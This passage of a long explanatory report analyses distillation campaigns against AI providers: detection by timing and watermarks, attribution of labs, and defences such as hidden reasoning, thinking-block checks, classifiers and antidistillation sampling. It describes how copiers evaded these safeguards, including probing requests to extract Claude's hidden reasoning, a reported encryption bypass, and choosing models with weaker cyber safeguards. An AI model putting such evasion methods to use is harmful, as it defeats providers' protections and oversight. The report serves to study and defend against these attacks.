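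Honest groups that behave exactly like a copying campaign limit detection in a way that better software can't fix. If such groups appear in a share π of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks, no test based on requests alone can catch the campaign more often than α ÷ π. For example, if these groups appear in one week out of ten and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, a test can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time.

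The test conditions were also easier than those a real provider would face. The 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of all the accounts in each test, and when the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. The best detector's success fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign built up slowly while the detector was still learning what normal traffic looked like. Relays are probably even harder to detect, because the questions come from real users. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwards its customers' questions to Claude in this way.

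(Staying hidden was expensive for a copier without customers of its own. Campaigns that escaped every detector gave a small student model at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign gave it. That comes from one very small model and one maths test.)

When the detector did fire, it was usually right about the accounts it picked out, but it picked out few of them. In the earlier experiments, one version flagged groups that were 94 to 100% conspirators yet contained only 12 to 31% of the campaign. Khilar's paper on dispatchers deals with finding the rest from timing. A dispatcher is the piece of software that decides which account each request goes through. If eight automated workers share 40 accounts, and each waits for its answer before sending another request, there are never more than eight requests in progress. The accounts end up taking turns. Khilar measures this with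 a ratio:

R = variance of the total number of requests in progress ÷ sum of the variances for each account

R is about 1 for unrelated users, because their busy and quiet spells are independent. It is about 0.2 for eight workers that are each busy 80% of the time.

Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, a provider could use timing to rank the others within 20 minutes. For several common kinds of dispatcher, a random campaign account had a 92% to 100% chance of ranking above a random unrelated one. For other dispatchers in the same live test the chance was between 64% and 81%, and for a group of AI agents in an earlier run it was 50%, no better than chance. Some ways of organising the work leave no trace in the timing. Khilar also notes that timing can show that accounts share machinery, but not why. The method found an ordinary company's accounts almost perfectly, because the company shared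 out its work in the same way.

### Evidence in the rival's model

A provider can also look for traces of its answers in the rival's finished model. This doesn't require catching the requests, so it could in principle expose a lab that bought old transcripts without ever querying the provider's model.

The usual method is a watermark, a statistical pattern that a secret key introduces into a model's choice of words. In one common design, the key sorts the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list at every step, and the teacher leans slightly towards green. A reader notices nothing. A student trained on enough of this text picks up a diluted version of the same habit, and researchers call such watermarks radioactive. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) turns this into a formal test, which assumes that the student has nothing to do with the key and asks how surprising its output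 would then be. If half of all tokens would be green by chance, the probability of seeing an excess of at least ε among n independent tokens is at most

e^(−2nε²)

A model that wasn't trained on the provider's answers would have at most a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing at least 52% green tokens in a sample of 10,000. If only 51% are green, the provider needs 40,000 tokens for the same confidence, which is still not much text to request from a rival's public model.

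Experiments suggest that watermarks in a model's answers carry over to models trained on them. In *TextSeal* (2026), researchers trained student models on reasoning traces that a teacher model wrote with three different watermarks. All three were detectable in the students, at levels far beyond the threshold for significance. The test requires the student's own probabilities, which are available when its weights are public, and many Chinese labs publish theirs. For closed models, *Watermark Basins* (2026) offers a test that doesn't need access to the model's internals. It builds on an earlier finding in image recognition, where marking 1% of the training data was enough for detection.

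A teacher model's scores can also carry a mark. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) tests this on student models that never see the teacher's text and learn only from its scores. Adjusting the scores gave the students a recognisable preference for certain forms of answer and certain ways of solving a problem. The preference survived further training, though a deliberate attempt to remove it weakened it more than further training did. This method is relevant to the labs that allegedly used Claude as a judge.

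All these methods require the provider to plant the mark before the copying happens. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) makes this objection and adds that a watermark may make the teacher's answers worse. The alternative is to ask both models carefully chosen questions and look for similarities that suggest copying. But two models can resemble each other for innocent reasons, such as training on the same public data, whereas a model would not match a secret key by coincidence.

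Claude's own watermark came too late to settle any of the present disputes. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would mark their text using a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID. (SynthID was among the three marks that carried over in the *TextSeal* experiments.) The company said it was doing this to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that it would add the mark to older models over the coming months. The campaigns it had reported up to July took place before the mark was introduced. The mark is also weaker in code and factual passages, where there is often only one right next word, and code is a large part of what the labs allegedly want. Prose explanations and reasoning would hold more of it. If a lab passed its data back through a marked Claude to clean it, as Zhipu allegedly did with an earlier version, any passages Claude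 rewrote would carry the mark.

A positive result could still be disputed. Claude's watermark doesn't identify a user or account, so it could show that a model had been trained on Claude's text but not who supplied that text. As people post more marked text online, a developer might also absorb some by training on the web. A faint mark would therefore prove little, but a very strong one, concentrated in the skills that a campaign had targeted, would be hard to explain by web training.

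### Naming the lab

A provider that finds a campaign still has to work out who is behind it, because the accounts belong to resellers or to people who don't exist. In February Anthropic said it had identified each lab with high confidence from matching IP addresses (the network addresses requests come from), request metadata (technical information sent with each request), other signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases reports from other companies. Anthropic used metadata to trace DeepSeek's campaign to specific researchers, and matched the metadata from Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it relied on metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans.

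Some of these clues are stronger than others. An IP address may lead only to the reseller's server. Timing is weak evidence on its own, since Chinese labs release models so often that almost any burst of traffic comes shortly before a launch. Metadata that matches named staff is much stronger evidence, though Anthropic hasn't said what the metadata contained. It might be something like a username in a file path. This would show that an employee had used Claude. The employee could have been working on a private project, but that is unlikely to explain 3.4 million exchanges.

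The best evidence may be the requests from Kimi customers that Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded to Claude. A dishonest routing service between the customers and Moonshot could have forwarded them instead, but it would have had little reason to replace a cheap model with an expensive one. Customers who kept their conversations could also help check this claim, unlike most of Anthropic's allegations.

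Because labs share pools of accounts, Anthropic's count of each lab's requests is less certain than its identification of the labs. Crediting all of a pool's traffic to its main user would overstate that lab's total, so Anthropic has to attribute each request separately. It hasn't publicly explained how it does this.

Outsiders can't repeat the work, because the logs are private and full of customers' data, and "high confidence" has no number attached to it. The replies from China don't help much either. Alibaba had not responded to Reuters or to the state-owned *Global Times* when they reported on Anthropic's June accusation. Chen and Zhang instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. He did not address the accounts or dates in the accusation. Anthropic accused SenseTime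 itself less than three months later. China's foreign ministry had called the White House's accusations groundless in April, also without addressing the details.

The joint US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI adds little independent confirmation. It lists models and skills when describing what DeepSeek and Moonshot did, but doesn't show how the agencies traced the activity to either company. The list for DeepSeek includes GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which all came out after the stated period had ended, Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Of the 12 models on that list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller variant were available when DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. These date errors don't make the central accusation false, but they are a reason to put less weight on the details that outsiders can't check.

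### The two counts for Alibaba

Anthropic has given two totals for the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, and the gap between them is a clue to how much its monitoring misses. In a letter to two US senators on 10 June, it reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. In September it reported more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

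The periods overlap by 36 days, from 1 May to 5 June. The June count may have been complete, and the campaign may then have grown. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges fell within the overlap, about 122 million would be left for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or 2.2 million a day. The average in the June letter was 640,000 a day. Traffic would have had to more than triple and remain at that level for eight weeks, which is possible, given that Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million.

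Anthropic may instead have gone back and found exchanges it had missed. If traffic had been level from May to July, the overlap alone would have contained about 59 million exchanges, and the June count would have left out at least half of them. Both explanations could easily be partly true. Neither total rules out a large amount of traffic that Anthropic never found.

The number of accounts fell while the number of exchanges rose, which adds to the puzzle. The September report mentions nearly 5,000 accounts in the first of Alibaba's two main pools, and more than 3,500 at the peak, compared with almost 25,000 in June. Anthropic may have revised its view of which accounts belonged to Alibaba, or the June figure may have included many accounts that it had already banned and that carried little traffic. Daily totals for exchanges and accounts would help a lot in explaining the difference, but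 the September report gives only the overall count and the peak.

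## What does a provider learn by catching a rival during training?

Suspicion of distillation often comes after a rival's model is public, as it did with DeepSeek's R1. By contrast, Anthropic wrote in February that it had found MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running, and that this gave it "unprecedented visibility" into how a campaign gets from collecting data to launching a model. Anthropic did not name the MiniMax model or say when it first noticed the traffic.

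### What the MiniMax traffic gave away

MiniMax's requests concentrated on coding by agents and on tool use and orchestration, which means getting a model to call other software in a sensible order. That shows what the company was working on, but it had already been open about this. In October 2025 Willison quoted its head of engineering describing the M2 model as an "agentic thinking model" that thinks between steps as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. MiniMax also recommended that customers use Anthropic's software tools to access M2.

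The amount of traffic was less public and more informative. Interconnects suggests that each exchange might have contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 130 to 325 billion tokens. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open American model, had 20 billion. MiniMax would have discarded some of its data, but these figures suggest it was preparing a serious round of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look more like an experiment by a small team, and Interconnects doubts that much of the company knew about it.

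The requests can reflect Claude's strengths as well as MiniMax's weaknesses. A lab gains most from distilling a skill that it has no training process for, so heavy demand for a skill hints at a gap. But Interconnects described Claude Opus 4.6 as better rounded at agentic work than any other model at the time, so even a lab that was already good at such work might have wanted its answers.

Anthropic also checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. A roadmap gives the date a company hopes for, and traffic can show whether it is on schedule. Labs mostly use a rival's answers in the later stages of training, so a surge of collection suggests that the underlying model exists or nearly does. If collection continued well past the planned launch, the provider might suspect a delay. (Anthropic used the roadmap to help identify MiniMax, so the match can't also serve as independent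 proof that traffic predicts launches.)

When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax's software could switch teacher models with very little work, and that the company was still adding to its training data. It also suggests that MiniMax did little testing before the switch, because a day is too short to find out whether a new teacher's answers will improve the student model. Interconnects notes that answers from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

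Part of the shift could have more ordinary causes. A reseller might have moved its customers to the new model by default, and many programmers switch on launch day. Anthropic has not said what the other half of the traffic was for. Still, if the account is right, copying can begin the day a model goes on sale, and the follower's delay comes from the time it needs to train and test.

### Work in progress at other labs

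A provider can learn more from a rival that uses its model as an assistant than from one that only collects example answers, because a request for help with a training run may contain the details of the run. A request for an example shows which skill the rival wants its own model to have.

Anthropic alleges that SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs, which would be help of that kind. An agent that monitors a run normally reads the run's settings, error messages and measurements of whether the model is improving. Anthropic hasn't published these details, but they would have passed through its servers. They might also explain how Anthropic knew about SenseTime's purchases of transcripts, which took place elsewhere.

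Alibaba used Claude to work on its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, as well as on infrastructure and architecture. Its distillation also targeted kernel development, which means writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. A company with limited access to advanced chips has an obvious reason to want such code. Companies usually keep research on a new architecture from competitors until launch, but Alibaba's staff did some of theirs in Claude, a competitor's product.

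Anthropic identified Zhipu's cyber campaign before Zhipu released GLM 5.3, so it had reason to expect a model with better hacking skills before anyone outside Zhipu could test one. It also learned that Zhipu's employees had switched from Claude Fable to other models expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Because Claude was grading answers from another American developer's model, Anthropic could also read that model's answers to hacking problems, even though its developer had done nothing wrong.

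Grading requests could reveal even more when they contain the student's own answers, because a provider that kept the requests could follow the unreleased model's progress from week to week. Anthropic has not said that it tracked any lab's progress this way.

Some labs also reveal their methods by testing them first. One sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to draw out Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A provider that spots such a test gets a warning that a larger campaign may follow and learns which weaknesses to fix.

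The provider sees only part of its rival's activity. Interconnects points out that nobody knows how much the same labs used other American models, or used Claude without Anthropic noticing. A rival that expects surveillance could also send misleading requests, although it would have to pay for them. The provider may therefore misjudge how close its rival is, which matters if that judgment affects how much risk the provider takes to stay ahead.

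### When to stop watching

A provider that finds a campaign can ban the accounts immediately or leave them running while it finds out who else is involved. Anthropic says it prefers to trace the suspicious activity to an organisation first, so that it can act against everything the organisation is using, rather than ban proxy accounts one by one.

A few more days of investigation can reveal many more accounts, as OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, the company saw 16,000 requests that fitted one extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. That is about four requests each. Further investigation connected more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI had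 shut down the whole cluster by 28 July. If it had banned only the first 4,000, nearly three-quarters of the accounts would have stayed active.

The extra accounts may not all have been there on the 25th. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the number of suspicious users climbed to 15,000. He also reports that OpenAI spotted the activity on 1 July, whereas The Tribune says only that it began then, so during the quiet weeks in between OpenAI may have been watching the activity or may not yet have detected it. OpenAI attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot but published no technical evidence, and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

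A simple inequality describes the choice. Suppose the provider can already block a share *s* of the campaign's traffic, and one more day of watching would let it block an extra share *d*. The campaign will run for another *T* days after that. If the aim is to lose as little data as possible, waiting the extra day is worthwhile when

d × T > s

The left side is the extra traffic the provider will block later, and the right side is the traffic it lets through by waiting. Both are measured in days of the whole campaign's traffic. The campaign's size cancels out, so a large campaign is not in itself a reason to act sooner.

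In a hypothetical example, a campaign sends 1 million exchanges a day, and the provider has found accounts carrying 40% of them. With another day, the provider would find accounts carrying 5% more, and the campaign would then have 30 days left.

| | Blocked per day | Days | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban today | 400,000 | 31 | 12.4 million |
| Ban tomorrow | 450,000 | 30 | 13.5 million |

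Waiting saves 1.1 million exchanges overall, which is consistent with the inequality, since 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 is more than 0.4. Ten days later, the provider can block 85% of the traffic but is finding only another 1% a day, with 20 days to go. Since 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 is far less than 0.85, it should now ban the accounts.

The result depends heavily on *T*, which resellers can make very short by replacing banned accounts. If a rival needs three days to restore its access, *T* is in effect 3, and even at the start of the example, 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 is less than 0.4. A provider that is only learning which accounts to ban should then ban them at once and keep doing so. OpenAI does a good deal of this, acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

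Watching is more valuable when the provider learns something that stays useful after the accounts are gone. After the July campaign, OpenAI closed the loophole that had let the operators recover hidden reasoning. That fix works against new accounts as well as old ones, so its *T* might be months. Knowing which company is behind a campaign is also useful for a long time.

Providers can also learn from a ban. When traffic suddenly moves from one pool of accounts to another, as Alibaba's did, the move helps the provider link the two. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave scientists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and Anthropic says that what it saw next clarified its earlier findings.

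Good records also weaken the case for waiting to ban a rival. A provider that keeps its logs can ban a campaign immediately and study its past requests afterwards, losing only the requests the rival would have sent next. The shift in MiniMax's traffic might have been found this way.

The inequality includes only leaked data. A provider that also values knowing a competitor's plans has a reason to wait longer than the inequality implies, and waiting may also harm people outside the dispute.

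### Other people's secrets

Many of those people were customers of the Chinese labs. When Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, they sent whatever the customers had typed or uploaded to an American company. Anthropic's September report gives several examples:

- **Military surveillance.** A Kimi user whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, China's military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. It came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside army facilities.
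- **Police software.** Engineers working for a city police force in China used DeepSeek while building a system that compares people's movements with police records by national ID number.
- **Corporate plans.** An employee of a Chinese technology company gave DeepSeek the full specifications, organisation and strategic aims of a flagship AI programme.
- **Passwords.** An engineer building a system for a Chinese state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and working login credentials from several major companies. Another DeepSeek user exposed credentials for a Russian government database.

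The sessions Xiaomi replayed contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, who had no way of knowing that their sessions were being reused. The sessions were in at least a dozen languages. Many had come through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic found no sign that they included Americans' data.

A lab trying to learn from a competitor may therefore have given that competitor some of its own country's secrets. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities where appropriate, which leaves open whether any of this material reached the US government. In NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the same conduct by an American lab would be "a large privacy scandal". Moonshot declined to comment to the outlet, and DeepSeek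 and Xiaomi did not respond.

Beijing seems to have taken the leak seriously. China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) adds that the regulator summoned all seven labs in Anthropic's report before focusing on these two, and questioned staff at both. By 22 September it had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. The regulator polices data leaving the country and can order products withdrawn without going to court.

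*DeepSeek và Moonshot AI bị Trung Quốc điều tra*, a Vietnamese article based on The Information's reporting, says the Chinese regulator investigating the two companies is trying to establish whether police, military and state-linked data really reached American models. Alibaba is not the focus, although Anthropic accuses it of by far the largest campaign. That suggests the regulator is more worried about Chinese data leaving the country than about Chinese companies using answers from American models. The investigation doesn't confirm the accusations, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Ministry's position that they have no factual basis.

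### Can a provider read its lawful competitors too?

A provider's logs include requests from competitors other than the Chinese labs that break its rules. Software companies use Claude and GPT to write products that compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and smaller AI developers use them for everyday research. If Anthropic can tell from Alibaba's requests what Alibaba is building, it could presumably tell what these companies are working on too.

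To look for biological risks, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic wrote in its report that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" and that providers will see things even governments can't. It presents this visibility as a benefit for public safety, and in biology it may well be one. But a similar search of a lawful competitor's accounts would produce a list of that company's projects.

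Contracts limit how a provider can use what it learns from customers' traffic. In 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms ruled out training on customer data by default. Both companies normally deleted API requests within about 30 days, which gave them time to look for abuse. Anthropic could keep requests flagged as breaking its rules for up to two years. Confidentiality clauses in business contracts would generally forbid a provider from sharing a customer's plans with its own product teams.

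Terms of service have long banned customers from distilling models for "competitive purposes", as Interconnects points out. This gives providers a reason to examine what competitors do, because the ban is difficult to enforce otherwise. An investigator who clears a customer of copying may still have read about its next product. There is no public evidence that a provider has exploited such information, but a customer would have little chance of finding out.

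Zero data retention contracts offer stronger protection. The provider does not store the customer's text after answering, except for reasons such as legal obligations. In 2025 Anthropic's exceptions also covered combating misuse. A provider can still check requests as they arrive and keep records of billing and of the volume and timing of use, but it can't go back months later and read everything a competitor asked.

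Zero-retention contracts also protect people who evade the rules. The covert platform for scientists used a zero-retention service to hide its users' requests. But its developers used Claude for their own work through resellers and fake accounts outside that service, which probably helped Anthropic understand the operation. After the May ban, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention. Anthropic now argues that safe access to its most capable biology models requires some data retention. If providers applied the same reasoning to distillation, honest competitors would have to give up some confidentiality to help providers catch dishonest ones.

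Outsiders have few ways to check how a provider uses what it learns from an investigation. Security auditors examine who inside a company can open customer data, but their audits are not designed to discover whether a product team learned something from an investigator. Amazon accepted a more relevant check in 2022, when it promised the European Commission that it would not use independent sellers' private data to compete with them and agreed to have an outside trustee monitor the promise. AI providers do not appear to have accepted a comparable check.

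## How do providers respond, and what does it cost?

Providers try to keep copiers out, and they withhold the model's reasoning, which is the output most useful for training. Some of these measures barely affect honest customers. Under the harsher ones, a wrongly suspected customer can lose their account or get a worse answer than they paid for.

### Checks, caps and bans

The mildest measure is to check who is opening an account. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* lists stricter checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts among Anthropic's responses in February 2026. Anthropic has also asked some users for a photo ID and selfie since April. Such checks mainly make false accounts more expensive, and so far not by much. An Indonesian recruit and recruiter shared about $3 for each account. At that rate, 5,000 accounts, roughly the size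 of Alibaba's first alleged pool, would cost around $15,000 plus the broker's markup. Honest customers lose privacy because they have to hand over identity documents to use a chatbot.

A usage cap limits how much one account can send, so a general cap does little against a network that spreads its traffic as thinly as Moonshot's allegedly did. Anthropic also uses caps to penalize persistent abusers, according to The Tribune. That seems a better use of them, because a customer penalized by mistake can at least keep working slowly while they complain.

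Bans force copiers to keep buying new accounts. But a ban does much more harm to an honest customer, who may have built a product on the model, than to a reseller with thousands of other accounts.

### Blocking requests

A provider can also leave the account alone and refuse the suspicious request. Anthropic's detector for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning is a two-stage classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* shows why two stages help, though it describes an earlier system that looks for dangerous requests rather than copying. That system's first stage screens all traffic with a check that takes little compute, using Claude's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it works). Anything suspicious goes to a more powerful classifier that takes more compute. Because this second stage handles so little of the traffic, the whole system adds only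 about 1% to computing costs.

Blocking is easiest to justify when the provider would rather not give the answer to anyone. Anthropic built Claude Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse to stop hackers, but they also spoiled Zhipu's attempt to copy the model's hacking skills. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) consider the trade-off sensible in such cases but are much more pessimistic about general subjects. A mathematician and a copier may ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps makes the answer worse for both.

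### Protecting the reasoning

The APIs for GPT, Claude and Gemini return only a summary of the model's reasoning. The summary lets customers follow roughly what the model did and helps keep passwords and other secrets in the full trace from leaking. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that many providers have also restricted access to token probabilities because of the extraction risk.

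A summary clear enough to help a reader probably also helps a student model. Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on material derived from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the students that had learned from Claude's and GPT's summaries did about as well as students that had learned from the full traces. There was no such comparison for Gemini. The students had at most 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the tests covered only maths. But if the result holds for larger models, hiding the full trace protects providers much less than they would like.

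Anthropic has gone further and tied each trace to the conversation that produced it. Claude's API sends customers the reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's software can't read the block but sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the block has come back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages as before, and returns an error if anything has changed. Developers can choose to have the block removed instead, in which case Claude continues without its earlier reasoning.

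Anthropic introduced the check in stages. On Claude Fable 5.1 and three other models, it applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone.

A second check, on four recent models, allows only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, to use it. This makes it harder for a distiller whose account is banned to continue with the same material from another account. Anthropic also stops older models with weaker protections from reading traces that newer models wrote, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

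These checks are a nuisance for some honest developers. Software that runs long tasks often shortens the earlier conversation to save space, inserts reminders, or changes which tools the model can use partway through, and any of these can now trigger an error. Removing the thinking blocks avoids the error but can make Claude write significantly more, which costs the developer money, so Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap. It has released features to replace these practices in common cases. When developers leave earlier turns unchanged, the API can reuse more of its previous work, which makes responses faster and cheaper.

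### Charging for blocked requests

Since 24 September Anthropic has also billed customers for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers. If it charged the full price each time, a customer's cost per answer would be

price ÷ (1 − b)

where b is the share of the customer's requests that the classifier blocks. A copier with 99% of requests blocked would pay 100 times the normal price for each answer that got through. An honest customer with 0.1% blocked would pay about 0.1% more.

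The charge seems well targeted on average, but a developer whose ordinary work resembles extraction might have half their requests blocked and pay double. Anthropic limits the charge to filters that it says are wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that legitimate users can still be charged. The charge also does little to deter anyone using a stolen card, since the bill goes to the card's owner.

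### Anthropic's October results

Anthropic reported on 12 October that distillers were extracting around 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also said that its safety system had a false positive rate below 0.1% and was about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build bioweapons.

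A 90% reduction is much weaker than a 99% reduction. If the reduction applied equally to exchanges, a 90% cut to Alibaba's alleged 151 million would leave about 15 million, more than MiniMax's whole campaign in the February report. A 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million.

Anthropic took these measurements on its own platform, and KultureGeek points out that nobody has independently audited them. Internal and external teams tested the classifiers, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. That is decent evidence that the classifiers got better, but it doesn't confirm the size of the drop. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so if some distillers switched to methods that its detectors miss, the count would fall even though they hadn't stopped. The count also covers only reasoning, so it leaves out any lab that has Claude grade answers or write training tasks. Anthropic's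 figures also can't show how many distillers moved to another provider.

Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. At Alibaba's alleged peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, two hours would allow about 250,000 exchanges, more than DeepSeek's total in the February report, though a new campaign would probably start more slowly. Two hours is still far better than the weeks that some earlier campaigns ran.

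The company also says it gave up significant revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The token count is plausible, since Interconnects' estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange would put Alibaba's campaign alone at 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in $5 million, a substantial sum but a small share of the billions the company earns each year. The actual loss depends on the mix of models and on how much of the traffic came through discounted subscriptions.

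Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new distillation techniques, Clubic reports. When it published the results, the first new restrictions on API accounts had been in place for six weeks and the charge for blocked requests for less than three, so distillers had had little time to adapt.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI trains its models with distillation in mind, runs classifiers, adds protections to the API and investigates coordinated accounts. It says its updated safeguards are closer to the ones it uses for biology and cybersecurity.

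The drop in attack success rate from 54% to 0.2% that OpenAI reported in November is an average from an internal test, in which automated attackers adapted their attempts to the defences. If each of July's 16,000 suspicious requests had been one such attempt, about 8,600 would have succeeded at the old rate and 32 at the new one. OpenAI measured how often simulated attacks worked, whereas Anthropic estimated what actual distillers took. OpenAI's test also covers only attempts to recover reasoning that the model produced for an earlier prompt.

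Less is public about Google. Libon and colleagues write that providers such as Google and Anthropic use rate limits, monitor for coordinated activity and enforce their terms of service. Encouragingly, when outside researchers Javaheri and colleagues ran their experiments, Google had already closed a route to Gemini's full reasoning traces, though a related route still worked on the Claude and GPT models they tested. They reported their results to all three companies before publishing.

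### Making answers less useful for training

Researchers have also looked for ways to let customers see a full reasoning trace without giving a student model much to learn from. The best-known is antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, designed to work while the teacher is writing. The provider doesn't know what model the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. For each possible next token, it estimates how much training on that token would harm the proxy's performance on a chosen task, such as maths. It then favours the harmful tokens, provided the teacher also finds them plausible. At the usual setting for randomness, the chance of choosing token x is proportional to

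T(x) × e^(λΔ(x))

T(x) is the teacher's original probability for the token, Δ(x) is the estimated harm, and λ sets how much the harm counts. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%. If the first is neutral and the second is harmful enough to double its weight, the weights become 0.6 and 0.8, so the teacher now picks the harmful token 57% of the time.

Working out the harm directly would mean a separate training step for every possible token. Savani and colleagues found a neat shortcut. At the start, the provider makes a second copy of the proxy and nudges its weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task. Then

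Δ(x) ≈ (log W(x) − log P(x)) ÷ ε

where P(x) is the probability the original proxy gives the token, W(x) is the probability the worse copy gives it, and ε is the size of the nudge. In other words, a token is harmful if the worse model likes it more than the better model does. This takes only two extra runs of a small model for each token the teacher writes.

In their maths experiments, the teacher could still get 70% of problems right while students trained on its traces did worse than if they had never seen the traces. Making the teacher's choice of words more random had the same effect on students only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. The method is much better than adding randomness, but it still makes the teacher considerably less accurate. Libon and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at roughly 40% for the student and 20% for the teacher, and hardly anyone would pay for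 a leading model with that large a loss.

Customers can lose readability as well as accuracy. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, found that antidistillation sampling often produces unnatural or incoherent text at the settings that work against copiers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that tests of a defence should check whether people can still read and use the reasoning.

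Ma and colleagues instead let the teacher reason normally, then have a second model rewrite the trace so that it is worse for training but keeps the correct answer and the meaning. To find good instructions for the rewriter, they had a model propose some, trained proxy students on the rewritten traces, and used the students' scores to guide the next round of proposals. The best approach cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more than weaker ones, which is promising because real copiers have strong students.

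Rewriting a trace doesn't impair the teacher's problem-solving, because the teacher has already finished the problem. But the provider has to pay for a second model to do the rewriting, and a customer who reads the trace to check the answer may get a poorer explanation. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes altering only a few influential parts of each trace to limit this harm. This also makes the changes harder to notice.

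Later work has weakened the case for antidistillation sampling. In most tests, the copier asked each question once and trained on whatever came back. Libon and colleagues showed that small, realistic changes to this setup can reverse the conclusion about whether the defence works. Even ordinary data cleaning restored a significant part of the accuracy the student models had lost.

Javaheri and colleagues raise a more serious objection, because it concerns reinforcement learning, which most capable labs do anyway. They trained a student on traces produced with three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which reduced the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%, and then trained the student further with reinforcement learning. At the two lower strengths, the student ended up almost level with one that had learned from clean traces, and did better than one that had skipped distillation.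 Only the highest strength did lasting damage, but it also left the teacher close to useless.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs only an occasional success to build on. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A student that gets a problem right 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. It scores poorly on an ordinary test, but reinforcement learning can find and reward its occasional successes. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation is especially good at making such successes more likely, so a defence that makes the student unreliable may still leave the copier with most of what it needed. Their student had only half a billion parameters. They also didn't test rewritten traces, so nobody yet knows how much of Ma and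 colleagues' 61.3% would remain under the same test.

### Altered answers

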